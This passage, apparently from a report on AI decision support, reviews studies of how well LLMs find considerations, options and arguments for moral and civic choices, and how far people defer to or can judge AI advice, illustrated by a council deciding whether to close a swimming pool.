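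Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))). They fixed lay people's score at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying features in the published stories, so raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 on the published stories and −0.35 on the new ones, so raters would prefer its answer about 53 per cent of the time on the former and 41 per cent on the latter. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from lay people at identifying features in the new stories. The philosophers did not differ significantly from lay people at any task.

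The experiments differed in more than the amount of irrelevant detail. The published stories may have been in the models' training data. Most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second, and different lay people wrote the human answers. GPT-4o also helped to rewrite the new stories, which may have given it an advantage. In both experiments, Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first answer. This makes the models' success on the published stories more impressive and their failure on the new ones less damning. The raters' verdicts were also fairly noisy. On average, 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority, compared with the roughly 64 per cent expected if eight raters had tossed coins.

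The raters' question also mixes precision with recall. A model could lose a comparison because it listed something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls, or because it missed something important, such as the children. For a system that supplies considerations, missing an important one is much worse, because a reader can ignore an irrelevant item but may never think of the missing one.

### Points that experts leave out

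Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They reanalyse MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas by Chiu and colleagues (2025). For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a marking scheme listing the points a good analysis should make. Leading LLMs' essays earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks. The score roughly measures recall, with the philosophers' list as a proxy for everything that matters.

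Zhu and Lazar's first objection is that an essay writer may leave out a point they could easily have made. They therefore asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had. In a sample of 100 cases, schemes by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays scored between 68 and 72 per cent. Asking an LLM for a list is therefore probably a better way to get considerations than asking for an essay.

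But four small models covered 81 to 86 per cent, which is suspiciously close. Perhaps the philosophers' points are easy to find in a clearly written dilemma, or the LLM that checked for matches accepted loose ones. Zhu and Lazar also ran a cruder comparison of similarity in wording over 500 cases, which found no close match for 46.5 per cent of the philosophers' points. That method understates the models' recall because it can miss the same idea in different words, so their recall is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two results.

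Their second objection is that the philosophers' lists are incomplete. They compared the philosophers' schemes with those of 11 models on the 100 cases that seemed to contain the most points unique to the philosophers. Even in these cases, the models had 2.26 times as many unique points. The main kinds were:

| Kind of point | Only in the philosophers' schemes | Only in the models' schemes |
|---|---|---|
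| Consequences, harms and benefits | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights and autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom and framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Awareness of uncertainty | 285 | 829 |

Most of the models' lead comes from points about practical wisdom and uncertainty. Many of these are advice about how to think, such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, which may be sound but doesn't count for or against any option. On consequences, duties and roles combined, the models were only slightly ahead, with 1,448 unique points to the philosophers' 1,330. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not be substantive moral considerations.

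One of the dilemmas concerns a music journalist who must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations. GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist's lifelong love of the band could bias him, and suggested asking an editor. It didn't mention that another journalist might write the feature anyway, or that the rest of the band may be blameless. The philosophers had included both points, which bear directly on what he should do. The models also sometimes raised substantive points that the philosophers' scheme omitted. In a case about cooling the climate with aerosols, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the effects might be irreversible.

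Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. MoReBench's rules require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 44 per cent of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and the average score of 13 models' essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion required the point that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward, while the new version requires "the practical implications of declining medication". The new version is fairer for marking essays, since a good one could well omit the therapist's difficulty, but it is a worse test of whether a system finds particular considerations, because a vague paragraph about practical implications would now pass.

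Zhu and Lazar have good evidence that MoReBench scores understate how many relevant points LLMs can produce when asked for them. They have not shown that LLMs find more reasons than philosophers do. They also have not answered Kilov and colleagues' main point, because MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully curated, as they acknowledge. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional context shifted LLMs' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. However, Kilov and colleagues' six models are now old, and someone would have to repeat the second experiment with current ones to see how much of the problem remains. Neither result settles whether a model that lists the right points understands them.

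How well the system does for the council depends largely on the information it is given. If an officer types a paragraph about the pool, the officer has already chosen which considerations to include, and the system cannot take account of the Tuesday morning lessons unless somebody mentions them. It could still ask whether any schools use the pool. Identifying missing information was the only task at which at least one LLM beat lay people in both of Kilov and colleagues' experiments.

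### Finding options

Considerations only help people choose among options that somebody has thought of. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can come up with new options. They collected 307 dilemmas with two options each, based on film plots and on situations that AI systems might face, and added two options to each. One was a compromise that keeps something important from both sides. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone whom the original options ignored. A lease that reserves weekday mornings for schools would be a compromise between leasing the pool and keeping it, and a subsidised bus to the next town's pool would be a reframing.

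People with graduate-level education and LLMs both wrote new options for 164 of the dilemmas. Choi and colleagues compared the human versions head to head with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 on 100 items. The human compromises won 29 per cent of their comparisons overall, while each LLM's won 57 or 58 per cent. The human reframings won 24 per cent, compared with 54 to 68 per cent for the LLMs' reframings.

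The gap was smaller for feasibility, meaning whether an option would work in practice. Human reframings won 43 per cent of those comparisons, about the same as GPT-5's and well ahead of Qwen's 34 per cent, but behind Claude's 59 per cent. GPT-5 was best at reframing but only middling on feasibility. The judges were assessing sentences of about 25 words, and nobody tried to carry out any of the options.

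Extra options affect decisions. Five people voted on each dilemma, and in about 60 per cent of the dilemmas they preferred one of the added options to both of the original ones. Whether a person or GPT-5 had written the additions made almost no difference to them. Authorship seemed to matter much more to LLMs, which chose an added option 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had written it and 41 per cent when a person had. GPT-5 and the human writers supplied options for different dilemmas, so this doesn't prove that LLMs favour options written by LLMs. It is still a reason to be careful about letting an LLM shortlist a mix of human and machine proposals.

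### Whether everyone gets the same ideas

Good options may still be a problem if everyone gets the same ones. Suppose 50 councils are each deciding what to do with a pool, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of thinking of the bus. The chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, and the others can then copy it. If all 50 instead consult a system that has the same one-in-ten chance of listing the bus but gives everyone the same list, the chance that any council gets the idea is 10 per cent.

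*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, makes the same distinction between the quality of single ideas and the variety of a set. It warns that LLMs can produce ideas that people rate highly but that resemble one another. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), ideas from separate LLM sessions tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models' ideas were also similar and leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions. A council that consulted several models about transport might therefore get several suggestions for a booking app before it got one for a bus service.

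The best-known claim of this kind comes from Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers, the weaver in 13.6 per cent, and dozens of other images in the rest. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this example exaggerates the general problem.

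Schaeffer and colleagues make a more serious criticism of how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues scored pairs of answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same request also did. Answers to the same question share a topic and a style whatever they say. Some convergence remains after allowing for this, but less than the original figures suggest.

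Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), however, LLMs playing different people produced collections of metaphors that were less diverse than every human collection in the study, so the sameness probably doesn't just reflect human habits. How much of it reaches real users is less certain, because these experiments tend to send the same request repeatedly, whereas two councils would each describe their own town.

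### Missing perspectives

Councillors also differ in what they care about. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined whether groups of LLMs differ in this way, using 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, including a bridge in Fremantle and begging in Uppsala. In each of 1,980 runs, five LLM agents rated a set of considerations and ranked policies. In two-thirds of the runs they discussed the topic before answering again, and in the rest they answered again without discussion.

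The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, scoring 2.94 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.98 for people. But at the start, two agents' survey answers were on average only about 6.5 apart, while those of two people in the assemblies were 18.8 apart. Discussion brought people slightly closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart. The agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared.

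Flechtner also measured whether people who agree about the considerations agree to a similar extent about the policies. For each pair in a group, the measure takes the correlation between their ratings of the considerations (*r*₁) and the correlation between their rankings of the policies (*r*₂). The group's score is

1 − 2 × (the average of |*r*₁ − *r*₂|)

Two people can therefore disagree about everything and still score well, as long as their disagreement about what to do matches their disagreement about what matters. Deliberation raised this score by 0.099 in the human assemblies but by only 0.029 in the LLM groups with the most detailed instructions, and the statistical support for the LLM gain was weak. The LLMs did best on the Fremantle bridge, while their score fell on begging, so they may be more useful for practical decisions, such as one about a swimming pool, than for disputes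 about values.

Some of the sameness comes from the set-up, because most groups were five copies of one model with identical instructions and randomness turned off. But groups that mixed models from different companies still only reached a distance of about 9.5. The study is also only indirect evidence about how AI systems list considerations, because the survey supplied the considerations and the agents only rated them. It shows that the agents held a narrow range of views about which considerations count. A system with such a narrow range seems likely to leave out what other people would care about, but Flechtner did not test that.

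### How a list of good points can mislead

The errors described so far would do less harm if they were random. Suppose there are five considerations for closing the pool and five against, all equally weighty, and a system lists four for and one against. Each one it lists is true, relevant and as important as it looks. A councillor who checks them one by one will approve them all and conclude that the case for closure is four times as strong as the case against, when the two are equal.

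Checking the items cannot reveal this fault, because it lies in which considerations the list leaves out. Overall precision and recall don't reveal it either. A list of three considerations for closure and two against would have the same precision (100 per cent) and recall (50 per cent) as this one, but would be far less misleading. The fault shows up only when recall is calculated separately for each side, which gives 80 per cent for closure and 20 per cent against.

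A reader who knew these two rates could correct for them by dividing the number of considerations listed on each side by that side's rate. Four divided by 0.8 and one divided by 0.2 are both five, so the case is balanced. Readers rarely know the rates, though, and even the right rates would not make an estimate from a single list reliable. If the system lists each of the five opposing considerations with an independent probability of 0.2, it will list none of them in 33 per cent of cases, one in 41 per cent and two in 20 per cent, giving estimates of zero, five and ten. A councillor who correctly works out that four objections are missing also still doesn't know what they are. Considerations differ in weight in real decisions, so the missing ones could be trivial or decisive.

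There is some evidence that LLMs' omissions follow a pattern. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, points made only by philosophers were more often about general duties (101 against 31), careers, money and reputation (152 against 85), and effects on institutions and the public (198 against 135). Points made only by models were more often about deception and manipulation (185 against 23). If the case against closing a pool rests mainly on a general duty to the public, a system with this pattern of omissions could understate it even if nobody intended a slant. But neither Zhu and Lazar nor Kilov and colleagues counted considerations for and against each option separately, so their results don't give separate omission rates for the two sides.

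### Asking for the other side, and asking someone else

The easiest remedy is to ask the system for the strongest case against the option its list seems to support. In the example, this could bring out the four missing objections. The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues gives this remedy some indirect support, because seeing evidence for every price helped people. However, evidence from one model could not correct all of that model's mistakes.

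Asking for both sides can also make the arguments look more balanced than they are. If eight considerations favour closure and two oppose it, a request for five of each will produce three weak or invented objections and leave out three good points in favour. It is better to ask how important each point is, without setting a number, although the answer then depends on the system's judgement.

Telling a model to be less predictable has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model to work out what most LLMs would write and then do something else. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The effective number of ideas, a measure that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance. The share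 of all answers in which the labelling model could find no single clear idea roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a setting that makes word choice more random also increased variety but reduced fluency.

Flechtner tried to create variety with personas by giving the agents value profiles based on real citizens' survey answers. The distance between the agents rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, but their collective reasoning did not improve. That may matter less to a council that only wants a longer list of concerns, though a council with such a survey could read the citizens' answers directly.

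Consulting several AI systems helps a little. On Flechtner's measure, mixing models from different companies closed about a quarter of the gap between LLMs and people. But agreement between systems can give false reassurance, because the more alike the systems are, the more complete their lists will seem. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both, and the same method works for lists of considerations. If two independent lists contain six and five relevant points and share three, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. If the systems tend to find the same points, the lists might share five, and the estimate would be six even though the true total is still ten.

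People are a better second source than another LLM, because they miss different things. In Zhu and Lazar's 100 cases, a philosopher's scheme had an average of 2.3 points that one model's lacked, and the model's had 5.2 that the philosopher's lacked, so combining the two would improve on either.

Papers disagree about whether people or LLMs should propose ideas first. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* recommends that LLMs propose and people filter, while *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* recommends that people supply the ideas and AI improves the wording. The advice differs partly because the aims differ. A council with one decision to make wants to miss as little as possible, and an LLM's wide search is an easy way to get a long list. Fifty councils that want to learn from each other need their ideas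 to differ, and they will lose some of that variety if they all start from the same list.

Councillors can get much of both benefits by writing down their own points before they open the system's list. This also lets them estimate the rates that readers usually don't know. If, over several decisions, the councillors think of 20 sound objections to closures and only four appear on the system's lists, its recall for such objections is about 20 per cent. The estimate is rough, since the objections councillors think of may not be typical of the ones they miss, but they could use it to decide which side of the list to distrust.

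## Whether people can judge the reasons a system offers

Having an AI system propose reasons and people judge them works best when judging a reason is easier than finding it. That often seems true. Someone stuck on a crossword clue, for example, can usually tell at once that a friend's answer is right. But a crossword answer also has to fit the squares, and councillors have no similar check on whether a reason for closing a swimming pool is a good one.

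### Relevance, truth and sufficiency

Most councillors could dismiss point (c), the famous swimmer, in a few seconds because they know what a pool is for and what councils care about. Rejecting a point is still riskier than accepting one, because a councillor needs to see only one connection to the choice to accept it, but to reject it she needs to be confident that there is none. People are often wrongly confident about unfamiliar subjects. A patient who hears that grapefruit juice bears on which statin he should take may think it as irrelevant as the swimmer, but the juice affects some statins much more than others.

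The legal duty, point (e), is relevant but false, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. The system can produce the claim in a second, but the council's solicitor needs an afternoon to refute it. If the duty existed and the system had cited the Act and section, judging the claim would be much quicker than finding it, because searching the statute book for such a duty could take days, while reading one section takes minutes. How hard it is to judge whether a claim is true therefore depends a lot on whether the system also gives a reference to check.

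A councillor can't judge whether the saving in running costs, point (d), is enough to show that closure would save money overall until she has thought of the costs of closing, which are not on the list. The assumption that judging reasons is easier than finding them is weakest here, because judging whether a reason is sufficient includes finding the missing ones, and so can't be easier than finding them.

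### Acceptance rates

Two rates describe how well somebody judges considerations. Let *g* be the share of good considerations (those that are both true and relevant) that she accepts, and *b* the share of bad ones that she accepts. A councillor who accepts everything has 100 per cent for both, and one who tosses a coin over each point has about 50 per cent for both. Neither is distinguishing good considerations from bad, which would show as a gap between *g* and *b*. The same rates can describe how well she judges sufficiency, with *g* as the share of cogent arguments that she accepts and *b* as the share of arguments that are not cogent that she accepts.

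If a proportion *q* of the system's considerations are good, the proportion of good ones among those she accepts is

*qg* / [*qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

Suppose 80 per cent of a system's reasons are good, and the person judging them accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones. Then about 86 per cent of the reasons she accepts are good, only slightly better than the 80 per cent she would get by accepting everything. If 95 per cent of the system's reasons were good, accepting everything would give her 95 per cent. A council that ends up with mostly good reasons may therefore have a good system and poor judges, and it can't tell unless somebody measures separately how often the judges accept good reasons and how often they accept bad ones.

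The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues measured such rates for answers. Experiments on moral advice come closer to measuring how people judge reasons, because researchers can change the reasons without changing the recommendation.

### Moral advice with good, absent and absurd reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people who follow an LLM's moral advice are deferring to it or evaluating its reasons for themselves. They used everyday dilemmas, such as one in which someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

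In Study 1, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 out of 100 against 51.1).

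Study 2 tested whether an adviser loses influence after giving useless advice. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma and then asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. For example, the useless version told one person who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance sessions and three varieties of potted plant would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. Everyone then saw the original dilemma again, with the sensible advice from Study 1, and gave a second answer.

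The nonsense did not significantly reduce the influence of the final advice. The study's statistical model implies that selfish advice moved people about 18 points whether AdviceAI's earlier answers had been sensible or absurd, and that altruistic advice moved them about 6 points after sensible answers and 11 after absurd ones. The absurd answers may still have reduced the advice's influence slightly, but a rough calculation suggests that the reduction was at most about 5 points out of a total swing of 24. The shifts may be larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues used only two dilemmas and chose them partly because the advice had worked in Study 1.

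This result is consistent with people evaluating the reasons themselves, since a good reason is still good when it comes from a foolish adviser. It is also consistent with people deferring to advice because of how it looks, regardless of who gives it. To separate these possibilities, Study 3 varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the sensible version of AdviceAI, which recommended the selfish option. Some participants also saw the reasons from Study 1, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education. Others saw a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price, and that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward.

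| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 6.9 points more altruistic |

Landes and colleagues report an average change of 8.4 points for the first two groups combined, and the figure of 10 follows from that if the groups were about equal in size. The difference between good reasons and none was not significant. The absurd reasons pushed people in the opposite direction, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

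Participants noticed the quality of the reasons. Those who saw good reasons agreed more strongly than those who saw none that AdviceAI had supported its recommendation well, and more of them reported rethinking their answer. But their judgements did not move significantly further than those of people who saw no reasons. Participants also mostly denied that the advice had affected them.

### Whether the participants were deferring

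Landes and colleagues infer that people were deferring to the system. If people had moved because the reasons convinced them, removing the reasons should have reduced the movement, but it did not do so significantly. The absurd condition suggests that this deference has limits. On their account, people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if they see no obvious nonsense. If people judged each piece of advice by itself, that would also explain why AdviceAI's record made no difference in Study 2.

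The comparison between good reasons and none is inconclusive. The published figures imply that good reasons moved people about 3 points further than a bare recommendation did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7. Good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the recommendation's effect, and a larger study would be needed to tell which.

The "good" reasons may also have been weak. In Study 1, which used the same passages among others, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, and the altruistic advice at 79. One reason given for breaking the promise was that the uncle would probably understand. People who evaluated that reason for themselves and found it weak would have behaved much as these participants did. The main reason for selling online was already in the dilemma, and the version without reasons repeated the $300 offer,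 so it may have led some people to reconsider that reason.

None of these explanations easily accounts for the whole pattern. If people found the reasons weak, something else changed their answers, and the recommendation is the obvious candidate. But no group in Study 3 answered twice without advice, so some of the change could have come from being asked again.

Study 3 therefore gives good evidence that people reject ridiculous reasons, and fair evidence that a recommendation can sway them without reasons. It gives almost no evidence about reasons that are plausible but wrong. No councillor would accept a point about sentient laptops, but several might accept the one about the legal duty, and Landes and colleagues did not test reasons like that.

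### Reasoned and unreasoned advice about a trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found the same thing with a harsher dilemma. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The table shows how many people then thought pushing the stranger was right.

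| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but neither the argument nor the source made a significant one. When the advice came from ChatGPT, the gap between the two columns was 43 points with an argument and 54 without, so nothing suggests that a larger sample would have shown arguments helping. This makes it more likely that the small advantage of good reasons in Landes and colleagues' Study 3 was due to chance. But the bridge dilemma is a poor test of an argument's effect, because almost anyone can see without help that five lives are more than one and that pushing a man to his death is horrible.

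The sample also has a weakness. Krügel and colleagues kept only the people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This shows that those people took in the recommendation, but not whether they read the argument.

Krügel and colleagues' explanation is that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and people seize on advice as a way out. They also suspect that people decide first and credit the argument later. Among participants who had followed advice with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, while those who thought identical advice came from a moral adviser rated it 3.79. Participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority, so Krügel and colleagues think they compensated by telling themselves that its argument was strong. Participants may instead have expected little from a chatbot and rated it generously. The published version,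 *Justification optional*, draws slightly more tentative conclusions.

If people do credit arguments after the fact, asking them whether a reason was good is a poor way to find out whether they can judge reasons. The same doubt affects a dissertation by Wolff, whose experiments also found that AI and human moral advice were about equally influential. People were more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful. They may have evaluated it well, or they may have called it helpful only because they had followed it.

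In all these experiments, people were given a recommendation, which they seem to have followed. A system that only supplies considerations gives them no recommendation to follow, which is an argument for designs such as Miller's evaluative AI. But people could still defer to such a system about what matters, as some pilots seemed to when the display marked wet runways in red.

### Persuasive arguments and accurate ones

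Two large studies of political persuasion give reasons to doubt that an argument probably has some merit if it convinces most people who hear it. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 LLMs tried to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The figures here are from the July preprint, and *Science* published the final version in December 2025.

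The researchers gave each LLM one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the LLMs were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more people.

When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. A listener would hear roughly 16 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones in the first case, and at most eight and two in the second. The more persuasive conversations therefore contained more truth as well as more falsehood, and a person who changes her mind further because she has heard more relevant facts is not being irrational.

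Falsehood also did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive than accurate ones, but it is worrying that they were not clearly less persuasive.

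The second study bears more directly on whether people notice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared newer LLMs with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Although the debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, the LLMs moved opinions 4.6 points further.

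The advantage came largely from volume. An LLM's average message was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the LLMs to human speed and length, they were exactly as persuasive as debaters who had since been coached. The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The council's solicitor needs an afternoon to check one claim, and an unrestricted LLM made one about every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation.

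People largely failed to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent, though 13 groups are too few to conclude much from that difference.

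Persuasiveness is therefore a poor sign that a reason is good. If a false claim is about as likely to persuade people as a true one, the fact that a claim persuaded someone is almost no evidence that it is true. The 2025 study also suggests that when a council is choosing between versions of a system, a version tuned to be more persuasive may deserve more checking than the one it replaces.

These results concern accuracy, which is only one part of cogency. Neither study measured whether people could tell relevant claims from irrelevant ones, or a sufficient case from an insufficient one, and people may be better at that. The conversations also made claims hard to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of replies. Councillors who have a printed list and a week before the meeting are much better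 placed to do both.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the LLMs' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. This decline would do little to help a council that had voted on the evening of the conversation and sold the site.

### Checking claims with and without sources

People judge a system's answers better when they have sources to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to an LLM's answers tended to make people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Without sources, several participants relied on intuition, and one wrote that "my gut was my best answer".

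Some participants, however, found an answer more credible because it had sources, and took missing sources as a warning sign. This rule is useful as long as systems cite sources only when they have good ones. If a system attaches links to everything, the rule will mislead readers, and only those who open the links can avoid this.

Even opening the link may not be enough. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of citations that LLMs had invented, says that citing a real source that does not support the claim is a more common error and harder to detect. For the council, this could be a genuine Act of Parliament that mentions public baths but imposes no duty to provide them. A councillor who checks only that the Act exists would miss the error, and one who reads the section might still need the solicitor to explain what it requires.

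*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots, separates several things that people might mistake for evidence. An answer may mention an official report without showing it, or may link to the report so the user can inspect it. A user may also ask the chatbot to confirm what it said, but then the system is checking its own claim. The analysis sorts each user's next message into accepting, checking or challenging the answer. These records are valuable because they come from ordinary use, but they leave out what people do elsewhere. A user who continues the conversation may have accepted a claim without thinking, or may have looked it up elsewhere and found that it was right.

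*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users about how often they verify answers, what steps they take and why. Self-reports can show what people believe they do, but not how many errors they catch. The moral-advice experiments give another reason for caution, because participants said they trusted the LLM less than the philosopher but followed its advice just as readily.

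Experience of errors doesn't reliably make people more careful. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that false or invented answers had left their trust in LLMs unchanged, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a large one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, since people who were already sceptical have no reason to change, and hardly anyone in the study claimed to trust LLMs without reservation. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. That is a sensible policy, but people also most need help with those questions and find it hardest to check the answers.

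### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics is the best case for the idea that judging is easier than finding. A proof that took years to discover may take a computer minutes to check, once someone has written it in a formal language. A program called a proof assistant tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or whether a person or an LLM wrote it. For the theorem as written, *g* is about as close to 100 per cent, and *b* to zero, as any human institution could get.

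This works only for proofs written in a form that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, and only some of them had formally verified proofs. Mathematicians have to read the others themselves, looking for steps that seem right but are wrong. If each took a week, a hundred would take one mathematician about two years. A model can produce plausible proofs much faster than mathematicians can check them, so without formal verification, people have the same problem judging proofs as they do judging the legal duty on the council's list.

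Formal verification also leaves some judgements to people. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because a program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians must also decide which of several hundred correct theorems deserve their attention, because the program accepts any valid proof, whether of a trivial fact about large numbers or of a result that opens up a new field. They can delay that decision with little harm, since the theorems will remain true.

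The council can hand over much less. A spreadsheet can check the arithmetic in point (d) once somebody has entered the missing costs, and a solicitor can settle point (e). Before they vote, the councillors themselves have to decide whether the saving matters more than the school swimming lessons.

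## When to rely on a system's own judgment of relevance and cogency

The councillors could check five points before a meeting, but a public consultation about the pool might bring in 2,000 comments, from which an AI system could extract several hundred points, too many for them to check. They might let the system discard the points it judges irrelevant or badly argued, and read only the rest themselves. Whether that is sensible depends on how well such systems judge arguments, and on what else could justify relying on them.

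### Choosing the better of two arguments

In most tests, an LLM is given two arguments on the same topic and asked which is better. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 LLMs with crowdworkers who had judged the same pairs for logic, persuasiveness and helpfulness in resolving the disagreement. The best model scored 0.493 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is unclear whether this score is poor, because only one crowdworker judged each pair and we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

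*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested two of Google's Gemma 4 models on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had scored for quality. Each model was given every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In the table, accuracy is how often a model chose the argument that people rated higher, counting only pairs where it made the same choice both times.

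| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people rated the two about equally | 55% | 57% |
| Accuracy when people strongly preferred one | 93% | 95% |
| Choice changed with the order, ratings about equal | 35% | 17% |
| Choice changed with the order, strong preference | 23% | 3% |

Both models could tell a much better argument from a much worse one, but did barely better than chance when the two were close in quality. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared the larger model with three experts on a smaller set of arguments. Its rankings correlated with theirs at 0.45 to 0.47, while the experts' rankings correlated with each other at 0.43 to 0.55. The model therefore agreed with the experts only moderately, but about as well as they agreed with each other.

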